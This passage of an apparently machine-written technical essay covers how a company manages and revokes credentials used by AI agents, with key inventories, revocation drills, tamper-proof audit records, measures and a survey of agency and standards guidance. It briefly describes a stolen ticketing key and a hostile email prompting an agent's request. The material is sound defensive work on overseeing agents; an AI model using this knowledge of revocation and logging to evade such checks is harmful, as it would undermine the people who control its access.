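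An attacker might cause an outage to force the company onto this emergency path. The administrators therefore check a separate copy of the suspension list before they create anything, so that a suspended agent stays suspended however long the outage lasts.

### An inventory of what depends on each key

The company can disable the ticketing key at 02:14 only if it knows what else will stop. Its inventory has an entry for each credential:

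```
credential:       ticketing key B
permissions:      open and update tickets; create forwarding rules
used by:          broker, for the mailbox agent and the returns agent
copies:           main vault; nightly vault backup
owner:            head of support engineering
deputy:           support engineering team lead
if disabled:      new tickets wait in the queue
standby:          ticketing key C, second vault
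last drill:       3 November 2026
```

The entry never contains the key itself. The company can fill in much of the "used by" line from the broker's log, which records the programs that have used the key. But a log of the last 30 days will miss a program that runs once a year. Programs that have their own copy of the key won't appear in the broker's log, so the company also has to compare that log with the ticketing service's log.

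### Rehearsing a revocation

The monthly replacement of the ticketing key only partly rehearses the response to a theft, because the new key is working before the old one stops, whereas in a real theft the old key stops first. So once a quarter, the company disables the active key during working hours without preparing the broker. Any unlisted program that uses the key will then fail while the people who can fix it are at work.

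Each service needs a different drill:

| Service | What the company does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Revokes the refresh token of a test mailbox | The agent stops and asks its owner for consent |
| Cloud store | Tells the issuer to refuse the agent | Access ends within an hour, and the agent queues its files |
| Ticketing service | Uses the decoy, then disables the active key | The standby works within 15 minutes |

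The ticketing drill also tests the log search. Beforehand, a colleague creates a harmless forwarding rule and a spare account without telling the person who will search the logs. If that person finds only the rule, the company learns, without losing any data, that its search is incomplete. Galluzzo and Regenscheid similarly recommend regular access reviews and exercises in which a team plays the attacker.

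### Records for a later inquiry

After an incident, somebody may need to know why the agent made a particular request. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each important action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They say that few documented systems reliably allow all three. The broker can collect most of the necessary information when it handles a request:

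```
time:           02:21:07
agent:          mailbox agent, copy 3
acting for:     support manager
task:           support-mailbox project
request:        open a ticket
service:        ticketing service
credential:     key C, fingerprint 9f2c
prompted by:    message 48213
decision:       allowed under rule 12
```

The "prompted by" line could lead an investigator to a hostile email. The fingerprint is a keyed hash, which identifies the credential without revealing it. The record contains the message's number instead of its text, so access to the log doesn't by itself give anyone access to customers' mail.

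The broker can add records but can't change or delete them, and the agent has no access to them. The company keeps them for 180 days. If misuse begins just after the manager confirms the agent, she may not review the agent again for 90 days, which leaves investigators at least another 90 days before the earliest records of the misuse are deleted.

The broker can't record what a thief does with a copied key, so the company needs the ticketing service's own logs. Before signing a contract, the company should ask whether the service records who created each forwarding rule and how long it keeps those records. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require cloud providers to give federal agencies information about their token logs, but a private customer may have to negotiate for it.

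### Four measures

The company tracks four numbers. Each can look better than it should if the company defines it carelessly.

| Measure | Definition | Illustrative target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credentials with an owner | Credentials whose owner still works at the company and has confirmed them in the last 90 days, divided by all working credentials that the company knows about or has found in scans | 95% |
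| Time to revoke | Time from the first alert until every service refuses the credential | 10 minutes |
| Share of false revocations | Automatic suspensions and revocations that an inquiry finds unnecessary, divided by all that it has reviewed | Below 10% |
| Last successful drill | Days since the company last met every time budget and found everything planted | 90 days or less |

The percentage of credentials with an owner depends most on which credentials are counted. If the inventory lists 120 credentials and 108 have an owner, the share is 90%. If a scan then finds 30 more working keys that nobody owns, the true share is 72%. The company could reach 100% by naming the head of security as the owner of every credential, so it should also report the largest number of credentials that any one person owns.

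In the theft above, the program disabled the key ten seconds after the alert, but the company took another minute to confirm that the key was refused, so the time to revoke was 70 seconds. The forwarding rule stayed in place for about 66 minutes after the alert, so the company should also report the time until it removed the last access it found. The median and the worst case are more useful than an average, which would hide a single very slow revocation.

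The company should calculate the share of false revocations separately for each trigger. Suppose it reviews 40 automatic revocations in a quarter and finds that six (15%) were unnecessary. If all six came from the 12 alarms about unusual behaviour, half of those alarms were wrong, and the overall figure obscured this because the other triggers were reliable. A share of zero could mean that the rules act too seldom. The company can't count the thefts it never detects, but it can run drills to check whether it would detect a simulated theft.

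### What official guidance asks

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has a project on agent identity that hasn't yet produced a practical guide. It began with the 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, in which NIST asks how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys but doesn't say. In November 2026 NIST was still inviting comments through the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) NIST has released a summary of the comments it received and plans to publish more resources as they are ready. The listing for a conference talk by Galluzzo also describes the demonstration project as "planned".

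IR 8587 gives much more detail, but it is also a draft. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026 and still called it a draft in a later post on agents. It is for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and is voluntary unless another policy or a contract requires it. It covers signed tokens, so the ticketing key, the weakest credential in this deployment, is mostly outside its scope.

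CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on 1 May 2026 with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CyberScoop, the agencies recommend that every agent have a verified cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials, and that a person approve its high-impact actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The company's mailbox and cloud store come close to meeting these recommendations, but its static ticketing key doesn't, which is a good reason to keep that key on a list of exceptions with a review date.

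OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, has one list for machine identities and another for AI agents. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) reports that improper offboarding (leaving accounts and keys active after they are no longer needed) ranks first on the machine identity list, and that over half of organizations have no formal process for removing them. Long-lived secrets rank seventh, according to *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation. By that ranking, the manager's 90-day confirmation addresses a bigger risk than the monthly key replacement does, although the list covers machine identities in general and not just agents. Otsuka and colleagues say the list for AI agents suggests ways to reduce each risk but doesn't specify authorization controls that a company could implement directly.

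The Internet Engineering Task Force has finished many of the general standards that the deployment uses, but its work on agents is at an early stage. An April 2026 review of this work by Otsuka and colleagues describes AIMS, a draft that combines existing standards to cover an agent's identity from creation to retirement. AIMS is an individual submission without the standing of a finished standard, and its security sections were incomplete. NIST lists two other specifications as still in development: WIMSE, for identifying programs across several systems, and Transaction Tokens, for carrying the limits on a request through a delegation chain.

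| Task | Finished or in production use | Draft or still developing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent's program | SPIFFE | WIMSE, AIMS |
| Issue and protect tokens | OAuth 2.0, token exchange, DPoP, mutual TLS | Transaction Tokens, OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation |
| Check tokens | Token introspection, Shared Signals Framework, CAEP | CAEP Interoperability Profile |
| Cancel tokens | OAuth token revocation | Global Token Revocation; Token Status List, a draft in December 2025 |
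| Manage agents' credentials as a whole | Joint guidance from five countries | NIST's agent project, IR 8587 |

The company can build all three connections with what is in the middle column. If it wants to try one of the drafts, it should do so in the broker or the issuer, where it can adapt to a new version without changing every agent.
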